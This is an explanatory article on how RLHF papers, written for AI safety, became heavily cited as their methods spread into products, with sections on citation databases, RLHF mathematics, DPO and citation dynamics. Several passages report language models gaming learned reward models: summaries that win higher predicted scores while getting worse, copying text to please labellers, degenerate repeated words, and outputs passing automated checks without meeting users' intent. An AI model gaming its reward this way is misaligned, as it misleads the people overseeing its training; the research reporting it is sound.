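# Citation counts of AI safety papers whose methods were adopted to make AI more capable

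## What citation counts measure and why safety papers raise a special problem

A citation count is the number of later papers that list a given paper among their references. Universities, funders and researchers treat it as a rough measure of how much a piece of research has mattered. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some of its best-known papers were written to make AI safer, but companies adopted their methods because the methods improved AI products, and the papers went on to be heavily cited.

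The usual example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them a scoring rule. A person repeatedly picked the better of two clips, each a second or two long, and the program learned its goal from those choices. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, presented the method in its announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), as a step towards safe AI and as typical of its safety team's work.

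Five years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text. The method was by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI made the resulting models, called InstructGPT, the default on its service for outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) to a product.

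A bibliography page from May 2026 lists 19,484 citations for the paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Paper Digest, a website that ranks conference papers by influence, placed that paper first among all those from NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in its March 2026 edition. It placed the paper by Christiano and colleagues fifteenth for 2017. These numbers are much clearer evidence of the papers' popularity than of their effect on safety.

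### Who counts citations

The three free services that matter most in this field are Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Google Scholar offers the most widely used free author profiles with citation counts, according to *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026). *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) reported that Semantic Scholar, which belongs to the Allen Institute for AI, covered more than 200 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. OpenAlex, an open database, held 271.3 million works in November 2025, according to *OpenAlex* (2025).

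Google Scholar and OpenAlex can give very different totals for the same paper. According to Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*, Google Scholar includes citations in books and in preprints (papers that authors post online before formal publication). It also tends to combine the citations to different versions of a paper. OpenAlex mainly counts citations from formally published literature and keeps separate records for the preprint, the conference paper and the journal article, so a work's citations may be split among them. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, a 32-fold gap. An April 2026 listing of the OpenAlex record for Ouyang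 and colleagues' paper showed 4,260 citations, less than a quarter of the figure on the May page.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* plays down the problem, arguing that using a single database throughout leaves relative rankings mostly intact. That is reasonable for comparing large areas of computer science, but less so for AI safety. Much safety work circulates only as preprints, reports and blog posts, so the choice of database could lower some papers' citation counts far more than others'.

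Some citations are also false. Naddaf and Quill describe one case in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a dental journal had cited his work, but he could not recognise the reference. Tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references.

### Why people read counts as a sign of quality

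The reasoning for using citation counts to evaluate research goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton. Scientists cite work to acknowledge its influence on them, so a paper's count should reflect its influence on later research. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) calls this the core rationale for the practice. People also cite for many other reasons, but the idea is simple, the counts are easy to obtain, and institutions rely on them. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) says that evaluators sometimes regard citation indicators as gold standards. It also reports a Springer Nature survey of 3,827 researchers in which only 2% described exclusively qualitative assessments of their work. Ai2, the institute behind Semantic Scholar, states in *Making AI citations count with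 Asta* that citations influence who gets a job, a promotion or a grant.

*Citations* (2016) observes that citation researchers, when asked whether counts show quality, tend to fall back on saying that counts show "impact". Ben Martin and John Irvine distinguished the two in 1983, and *How to evaluate individual researchers working in the natural and life sciences* (2013) reproduces their definitions. A publication's impact is its "actual influence on surrounding research activities at a given time", while its quality is "how well the research has been done". A flawed paper can therefore have impact if many researchers argue about it.

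The sociologist Stephen Cole found that citation counts correlate highly with other measures of quality, provided that "quality" means research that other scientists find useful in their current work. That definition is a problem for safety papers, because other scientists can find a method extremely useful for reasons unrelated to safety.

Later work on research evaluation usually splits quality into rigour, originality and significance. Citations best reflect scientific impact, and *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) warns that they may undervalue research whose strength lies in rigour, novelty or its effect on society. A paper's safety value is how much it reduces the risk of harm from AI, directly or through later work. That is an effect on society, so it would be among the qualities that citations capture least well even if no company had ever used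 RLHF.

Citation counts also depend on the size of a paper's audience. According to a University of Toronto report, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Nature* that AI papers have an advantage in citations because so many fields draw on them. The report also lists "Attention Is All You Need" as the seventh most-cited paper of this century. A safety paper gains access to that audience when its method spreads into general machine learning, but not when only safety researchers can use it, however good it is.

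### Motive, topic, use and value

The phrase "a safety paper" runs together four separate facts.

- **Motive** is why the authors did the work. A safety-motivated paper is one whose authors undertook it to reduce risks from AI, whatever other people later used it for.
- **Topic** is what the paper is about. Drawing the boundary of "about safety" is hard enough to be a research problem of its own.
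- **Use** is what other people do with the paper.
- **Safety value** is the reduction in risk that results.

A citation count measures only use, and only by people who write papers. An engineer who builds a product on a method without publishing a paper doesn't add to the count.

InstructGPT shows how much the four can differ. The motive was safety, as the paper came from OpenAI's alignment team and was meant to develop general methods that would also work on future, more powerful systems. The topic was more everyday. The team trained the models largely on requests from customers, and 45.6% of those were for plain text generation, such as writing a short story. As for use, a firm can train a customer-service model on human ratings and cite the paper without considering risk. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly fine-tuned models on human data to get good performance on their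 own task rather than to advance alignment. The safety value is harder to judge. The models made up facts less often than GPT-3, but when a user told them to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

The motives behind a single paper can be mixed. The introduction to the paper on the 2017 experiment starts with an engineering limit. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had succeeded mainly where someone could write down a clear reward. Christiano and colleagues argued that overcoming this limit could extend the reach of machine learning. They then discussed misalignment, the worry that a system will maximise the reward it has and still not do what people want. The public announcements presented the work more clearly as safety research. DeepMind (2017), the AI laboratory that worked with OpenAI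 on the experiment, placed it under technical AI safety. A company has obvious reasons to describe its research that way, so the announcements alone are modest evidence. Together with the paper's discussion of misalignment, they are enough to classify the paper as safety-motivated, though evidently not purely so.

### Capabilities and capability spillover

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, but the word also covers research aimed at making a system do more or do it better. Capability spillover occurs when safety-motivated work increases capabilities, or the money and effort spent on them. Some authors call this a "capabilities externality", after the economists' term for a side effect on people outside a transaction.

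The definition of spillover requires causation, which heavy use of a method does not establish. The users might have found the method, or one as good, at about the same time without the paper. This is a real possibility for RLHF. Christiano and colleagues listed a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, some of it from 2009, and described their own contribution as scaling the approach up to modern systems and harder tasks.

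Whether RLHF adds capabilities at all is also debatable. Human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But OpenAI suggested that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users struggled to draw out, since it took less than 2% of the computing and data used to train the original model. On a strict reading, then, the model learned little that was new. However, the distinction hardly matters to a paying customer, and a system that more reliably does what it is asked is more capable under the definition above.

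Some research counts as both safety and capabilities work. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* offers working definitions of each. Capabilities work enhances and expands the abilities of AI systems, which includes improving their performance on existing tasks. Alignment work makes the systems safe, reliable and aligned with human values. The essay's most prominent example of alignment work that also improves capabilities is RLHF. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time, while InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, did so 21% of the time. This is an improvement both in reliability and in performance on an existing task, and further measurement would not show that it is only one of the two.

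Those who call such work safety research argue that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a person's instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang and colleagues called the first goal misaligned for that reason, and alignment means closing the gap. They also wanted developers to adopt their method, and worried that developers might not adopt one with a high "alignment tax", the performance a model can lose when it is made safer. RLHF did at first make the model worse on several standard language tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training material back in. On this view, a safety method protects people only if companies use it, so commercial adoption is part of its success.

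The opposing argument, based on the same facts, is that a model that follows instructions better is a better product, and better products attract money and speed up the development of more powerful systems. Such a model also follows harmful instructions better. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their methods might make it easier to generate convincing misinformation or abusive content, and they thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they follow harmful requests.

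Much of this dispute arises because each side has a different risk in mind. More accurate human feedback makes a system less likely to pursue goals nobody intended, but it can also make the system easier to misuse and make racing to develop it more profitable. Classifying a paper as either "safety" or "capabilities" research obscures the fact that it may reduce one risk while increasing another.

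Citation counts for safety papers raise two questions. The first is whether citations depend more on how much a paper advances AI capabilities than on how much it improves safety. If they do, ranking safety papers by citations favours those that did most to make AI more powerful. The second is whether anyone can distinguish these two effects, either by looking at who cites a paper and why or by testing what its method does to a model.

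Spillover and safety value are harder to judge because they are not opposites, so heavy commercial use doesn't simply count against a paper. Wide adoption can put a protective method into systems that millions of people use while also making those systems more capable. A method can also spread just as widely and protect hardly anyone. A paper introducing either kind of method could have 19,000 citations, and the count alone would not prove spillover or safety value.

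## How RLHF went from a safety experiment to a standard way of building products

RLHF is a way to train a program when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot may satisfy a rough definition and still ruin the egg. Sometimes a person can demonstrate the task, but not when the robot has many joints and a shape unlike a human body. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

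### Learning a goal from pairs of clips

The 2017 method trains two neural networks side by side. One is the agent, which observes a game or a simulated robot and chooses actions. The other is the reward model, which takes what the agent observed and did at each moment and outputs a number, an estimate of how good that moment was. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
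2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The agent never receives the real score. In the Atari games, the experimenters blacked out the part of the screen that displays it.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the person's choices to the reward model's numbers. Let R(A) be the predicted reward added up over every moment of clip A, and R(B) the same total for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

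P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where exp(x) means e, roughly 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the totals matters, so adding five points to both changes nothing. Chess ratings rest on the same idea: the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Training the reward model means making a number called the loss as small as possible. For a single comparison it is

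loss = −[m(A) × ln P(A over B) + m(B) × ln P(B over A)]

If the person chose A, m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0. If the person chose B, the values swap. For a tie, both are one half. The system discards "can't tell" answers and sums the loss over the rest.

Suppose a contractor compares two clips from the shooting game BeamRider. In clip A the agent shoots an enemy ship, and in clip B an enemy shoots the agent. The reward model, early in training, gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the contractor picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the contractor picks B. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. An unexpected answer has more effect, because a vote for A pushes the two totals apart with a strength of 0.27, while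 a vote for B pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.73.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. This matters most when the reward model scores two clips far apart. Without the assumption, a gap of 10 points implies a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that the person picks the lower-scoring clip, and one mistaken choice adds 10 to the loss. With it, the probability never falls below 5%, and the same mistake adds only 3.

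"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This way of choosing pairs was crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

The robots were simple bodies in a physics simulator, and most of the eight tasks involved moving or balancing. For each task, a person compared 700 pairs of clips. Christiano and colleagues also trained some agents directly on the task's real scoring rule and others on comparisons that a computer generated from that rule. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the real rule in all eight tasks. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the computer's to equally efficient, except on the task where a robot called Ant had to walk.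 There they were clearly better, apparently because the contractors were told to favour an upright robot, which helped it learn.

Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and the agents improved substantially at most of them but often did worse than agents that could see the score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on a computer's flawless comparisons never matched those that could see the score. The agent trained on human feedback failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the comparable agent trained on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training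 run, so small differences between games mean little.

The method was meant to teach behaviour for which no scoring rule existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each of the main experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. An Atari clip lasted 25 steps, so 5,500 pairs of clips covered at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method needed roughly 1,000 times less human feedback than having a person judge everything the agent did. At the US minimum wage, about 5,000 Atari comparisons cost around $36, not much more than the $25 spent on computing.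 The researchers concluded that reducing the human effort much further would bring little benefit.

All of these results measure how well an agent performs a task. The experiment did not measure whether the agents were less likely to cause harm, and harm would be hard to define in Pong. The case for safety was that a future system that learns its goal from people's judgements, and keeps checking with them, should be less likely to pursue a badly written goal. One further test bore directly on this argument. Christiano and colleagues used computer-generated comparisons and collected them only at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the game, and the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. They concluded that human feedback should continue throughout training.

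### A first step towards harder problems

Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough for very capable systems. People can compare two backflips, but they may not be able to tell which of two long scientific arguments is correct, or whether a plan hides something dangerous. He was interested in methods that would help people judge such work. In "debate", two AI systems argue and a person decides who won. In "amplification", a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that handle parts of it. Both methods involve training a model on scarce and expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to show that such training was practical, so that people would take the harder problems seriously.

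*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) stated the same plan and applied the method to GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. It described this as important "both from a capability and safety perspective". For capability, automatic measures of text quality were poor substitutes for human judgment on tasks such as dialogue. For safety, debate and amplification need people and AI systems to communicate in language, but RLHF had so far worked mainly in games and simulations.

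For each piece of text, labellers now chose the best of four continuations, and the reward model learned to predict their choice. The language model then trained to raise its predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

adjusted reward = r − β × ln[p(new) / p(old)]

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, p(new) is the text's probability under the model being trained, p(old) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. For news summaries β was 0.1, so a summary that had become ten times as likely lost 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the text readable and similar to what the reward model was trained on. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

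RLHF was effective at changing a model's writing style with little human feedback. After a model was trained on 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was "positive and happy" text, and 86% of the time when the goal was vivid description. Training on another 15,000 choices made no clear difference.

Summaries went less well. After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred these copied summaries to human-written ones 96% to 4%, but they liked the post's first three sentences even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that busy labellers mainly checked for copying because it is a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best summary about 60% of the time, but with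 the labellers less than half the time.

The paper's closest result to a safety finding is the gain in accuracy. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the RLHF model to be accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model that had learned by imitating human summaries. Most of that gain came from copying text from the articles. The RLHF model's preference scores show that it pleased its labellers, but the experiment found that pleasing them can be very different from doing what the researchers wanted.

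In the same work, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest human ratings while keeping its English fluent. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

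### Better summaries and a limit on the reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), by the same group, fixed much of what had gone wrong. The team collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The team also used larger models in the style of GPT-3 and released a dataset of more than 64,000 comparisons.

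A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF beat the human-written Reddit summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries beat them in 43%. Part of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for them by about five percentage points, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time. It also summarized news articles well, despite being trained only on Reddit posts.

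This was strong evidence that RLHF worked very well, but not that it was the best use of the money. The human data took thousands of hours of labelling, and training the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one specialised chip running for a day). Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend the same labelling effort on extra human-written summaries for the rival model to imitate.

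The finding most relevant to safety was that training too hard against the reward model made summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with increasing pressure to raise the reward model's score. People liked the summaries more at first, then less as the score kept rising, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained hard enough against it will learn to produce outputs that score well because of the reward model's errors. The penalty for drifting limits the damage but doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

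Stiennon and colleagues said their long-term motive was concern that AI systems' mistakes will become harder to notice and more dangerous as the systems take on more important work. They were especially interested in tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate. They also said the techniques would work wherever people can compare outputs, including translation, speech and music. This broad applicability made the method promising for safety and also attractive to anyone trying to improve a product.

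### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues then extended RLHF from summaries to almost any request a customer might make. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages.

| Stage | What people provide | Training prompts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Example answers | About 13,000 | GPT-3 learns to imitate the examples |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers | 33,000 | A separate model learns to predict the rankings |
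| Reinforcement learning | Nothing new | 31,000 | The model from the first stage learns to raise its predicted reward |

Ranking saved a great deal of work because a contractor who ranked nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison went into the same kind of loss that Christiano and colleagues used. The last stage of training also kept the penalty from 2019, but applied it when the model drifted from the version trained by imitation.

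Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given carefully chosen examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model that had gone through only the imitation stage, so learning from preferences made the model more useful than imitating example answers alone.

The results on safety were smaller and less consistent. Ouyang and colleagues reported in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In the detailed results, they called the improvement "small but significant", and the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The more modest description is safer to rely on. InstructGPT also invented facts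 about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with a source text, which is clearer evidence of improvement.

When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and on two tests of social bias the model showed no significant improvement. RLHF teaches a model to do what labellers reward, so it makes the model safer only as far as they reward safety. Ouyang and colleagues partly chose this trade-off by having labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. Labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

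The alignment tax appeared in tests of reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of training brought the model above GPT-3 at sentence completion, but the model still trailed GPT-3 at translation and on two reading comprehension tests. Strengthening the penalty for drifting worked less well because it lost much of the improvement in predicted reward.

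Ouyang and colleagues found that, on their customers' tasks, RLHF improved a model's helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did, and cost a small fraction of what training GPT-3 did. They argued that investing in aligning existing models was therefore more cost-effective than training larger ones, which gave companies a reason to use RLHF even if they had no interest in AI risk.

### From ChatGPT to preference data in 2026

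Customers could immediately see the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported an example from Jan Leike of OpenAI, who worked on both the 2017 experiment and InstructGPT. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if continuing a random web page. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

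In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public, having recently used RLHF in a product for outside developers. It trained ChatGPT with the same RLHF methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. People still dispute how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much came from its conversational format and a better underlying model.

Other companies collected preferences too. Anthropic had labellers for its early Claude models mark their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of a course on RLHF. The chip maker NVIDIA built and released preference datasets for its open Nemotron models.

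Developers also simplified the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023, uses the same human comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The idea follows from the penalty for drifting. Ziegler and colleagues had noted that, for any given reward, the ideal model has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to p(old) × exp(r / β). DPO turns this round and works out the reward from the probabilities. For two answers to the same prompt, A and B, the difference in reward is

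r(A) − r(B) = β × {ln[p(new, A) / p(old, A)] − ln[p(new, B) / p(old, B)]}

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that a developer can apply directly to the language model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the answer that people preferred and halved that of the other. The difference in reward is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 0.14, which gives a 53% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Since people did prefer it, training keeps raising its probability relative to the other's. DPO thus keeps the 2017 paper's way of learning from comparisons but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

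Another approach replaces human judgement with automatic checks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a maths problem or writes a program. Software then checks the solution or runs tests on the code, and the model is rewarded if the result is correct. This requires neither human comparisons nor a reward model based on them. However, the method works only where a reliable check exists, and an output can pass the check without doing what the user wanted.

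Human preference data therefore has a narrower role in 2026 than it had in InstructGPT, where it shaped behaviour on nearly every kind of request. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Even some preference pairs no longer need a person to judge them. A developer can pair a correct maths solution with an incorrect one, or ask a model for the same text with and without an instruction to use only lower-case letters, then mark the version that follows the instruction as better. In such narrow areas, automatic pairs can work better than judgements of overall quality.

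The market for human judgement is still large. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Companies also gather preferences from their users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side, and many products have thumbs up and down buttons. Arena, which began as a public website for comparing chatbots, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

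Lambert also thinks that RLHF was meant to align models with human preferences but that the practice has drifted towards making them effective. That fits the history from InstructGPT onwards, but outsiders can't easily test it for the leading companies, which rarely publish their preference data or the instructions they give to labellers. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later took them down. It now publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but outsiders can't trace how much the document affects the labellers' choices or how much those choices affect the finished model.

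## How adoption of a method turns into citations

After companies adopted RLHF, researchers had many reasons to mention it in their papers. Some used it and some tried to improve it, but many only needed to explain what it was.

### How a standard step becomes a standard reference

After ChatGPT, researchers began to study the parts of RLHF separately. Some proposed better reward models, and others built tests to compare them. DPO, developed at Stanford, removed the need for a separate reward model. These papers normally cite Christiano and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, or both as the source of the procedure. Papers that improve on DPO cite it and often mention the two older papers as background.

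Research on reward models grew quickly, and papers on them often cited one another. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, found exponential growth in the number of papers on Google Scholar that contain the phrase "reward model". For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann also took up to 300 reward-model papers from Semantic Scholar and examined roughly 10,000 of their references. Almost 40% of the references were to works with "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" in the title or abstract. The measure is rough, because those words also appear in reinforcement learning research that has nothing to do with human feedback. If a field keeps citing the same founding papers, their citation counts will grow about as fast as the field does, even if researchers learn nothing new from them.

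Many references contribute little to the argument of the paper that contains them. Gehrmann's own paper compares reward models with evaluation metrics, which automatically measure how good a text is. It cites Christiano and colleagues in its second sentence, straight after "RLHF", to show where the term comes from, but its argument doesn't depend on their Atari results. In 1978 Henry Small, who studied how scientists use references, called such works "concept symbols" because authors cite them as shorthand for an idea.

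In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan judged 41% of the references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics to be perfunctory, meaning that they acknowledged related work but were not necessary to the article. The sample was small and came from one field, and the percentage depends on their own judgement.

In a much larger survey, *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (2022), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields how much 17,154 of their references had influenced them. The respondents said that 54% of the works had influenced them little or not at all, but the most highly cited works were two to three times as likely as others to have influenced them substantially. The RLHF papers' large citation counts therefore probably reflect a lot of real influence.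 However, the researchers did not ask what the influence was for, so an author who learned from InstructGPT how to make a better chatbot would count as strongly influenced.

Authors also copy references from one another. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury detected this in *Read before you cite!* (2003) by studying misprints in citations. One well-known physics paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained an error such as a wrong page number. If every author had typed the reference from the original, nearly all the errors would have been different, but there were only 45 different errors, and one of them appeared 78 times. Dividing 45 by 196 gives 23%, and after further modelling Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of citing authors had read the original. Their estimate assumes that anyone who copies a reference has not read the work. But an author can read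 a paper carefully and still copy the reference from someone else's list, so the misprints are better evidence that references were copied than that papers went unread.

Copying reference lists also spreads their omissions. Gehrmann describes a line of research, mostly from 2016 to 2018, that used reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation programs. The reward usually measured how many words the output shared with a text written by a person, and some of the programs learned to write text that scored well but was not fluent. Stiennon and colleagues later had much the same problem with their reward model. According to Gehrmann, the InstructGPT paper cites none of this work. Anyone who bases a reference list on InstructGPT's will therefore credit the line of research that includes the 2017 robot experiment and leave out the one Gehrmann describes.

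### Methods lead the lists

In every field where this has been counted, papers on methods and tools collect more citations than papers on discoveries. *The top 100 papers* (2014), by Richard Van Noorden, Brendan Maher and Regina Nuzzo of the journal *Nature*, listed the most-cited works of all time. First was a 1951 paper by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on measuring the amount of protein in a solution, with more than 305,000 citations. The great majority of the hundred described experimental methods or software, and the paper that revealed the double helix of DNA did not make the list.

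*Nature* repeated the exercise in *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025), which ranked the top 25 papers published since 2000. Methods and software again dominated, while mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing and gravitational waves were missing, as Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* pointed out. A 2016 Microsoft paper on residual networks, a design that makes it practical to train neural networks with many layers, came first. The list does include some discoveries, such as the 2004 graphene experiments that won a Nobel Prize.

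The runner-up, a 2001 guide to analysing measurements of gene activity, shows why methods are cited so often. Thomas Schmittgen had used a formula from an equipment manual in earlier work, and a reviewer objected to citing a manual. He and Kenneth Livak, who created the formula, then published the guide so that people would have something to cite. Everyone who uses the formula can now cite it, whether they study cancer or crops, while a discovery mostly interests people who work on the same question.

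Papers about AI also have an advantage in citations. Four of the top ten papers on the 2025 list are about AI, including the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, which is eighth according to an account from the University of Toronto. On the all-time list, which Nature also updated, Lowry's protein paper was still first, but the residual-networks paper was already fifth by the median of three databases. The papers behind RLHF describe a method and are about AI, and both of these helped them become highly cited, regardless of how much risk they reduced.

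### How a lead in citations grows

A paper that many people have cited is easier to find, looks safer to cite and appears in more reference lists from which others can copy. Robert Merton described the general pattern in 1968 as the "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned it into a mathematical model in 1976 and called it cumulative advantage. In his model, the chance that the next citation goes to a given paper is

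chance = (c + 1) / (sum of c + 1 over all papers)

where c is the number of citations the paper already has. The added 1 gives uncited papers a chance. A paper with 99 citations is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with 9.

In the model, luck alone can give one of two equally good papers far more citations than the other. If neither has been cited yet, the first citation is equally likely to go to either. The paper that gets it then has a 2 in 3 chance of getting the next one, and if it gets that one too, its chance rises to 3 in 4. In the long run, every split of the citations between the two papers is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one ends up with at least four times as many as the other.

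Real authors pay some attention to quality, so the model exaggerates. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang looked for the effect in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014). They counted citations to papers that biomedical scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The appointment could not have changed the quality of those papers, so any extra citations must have come from the scientists' higher status. Citations rose slightly and briefly compared with those to similar papers by other scientists. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that showing researchers a low citation count made them think less of a paper, and that people read papers more superficially when they thought less of them.

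People had reason to use RLHF, as the comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3 made clear, so cumulative advantage cannot explain why it spread. It better explains why citations gather on one or two of the many papers that developed the method. Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models three years before InstructGPT, and their penalty for drifting from the original model became a standard part of the method. But an author who wants a single reference for RLHF in language models will probably choose the paper that others already cite.

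### Counts and rankings of the two main papers

InstructGPT had 19,484 citations in May 2026 but only 4,260 in OpenAlex's April listing, a gap too large to come from one month of new citations. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper had about 4,800 in a copy of a database record from spring 2026, which is a quarter of InstructGPT's higher count but slightly more than its lower one. Even ranking the two papers therefore requires using the same database for both.

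The main difficulty is that one paper can have several records, which Google Scholar tends to merge and OpenAlex keeps separate. The computer-science bibliography dblp, for example, lists the work by Christiano and colleagues both as a 2017 conference paper and as a preprint.

InstructGPT is especially prone to this problem. The bibliography page that gives the 19,484 figure lists the paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, as published at NeurIPS, but the ready-made reference on the same page cites the preprint. When an author pastes that reference into a new article, a database may file the citation under a different record from the conference paper.

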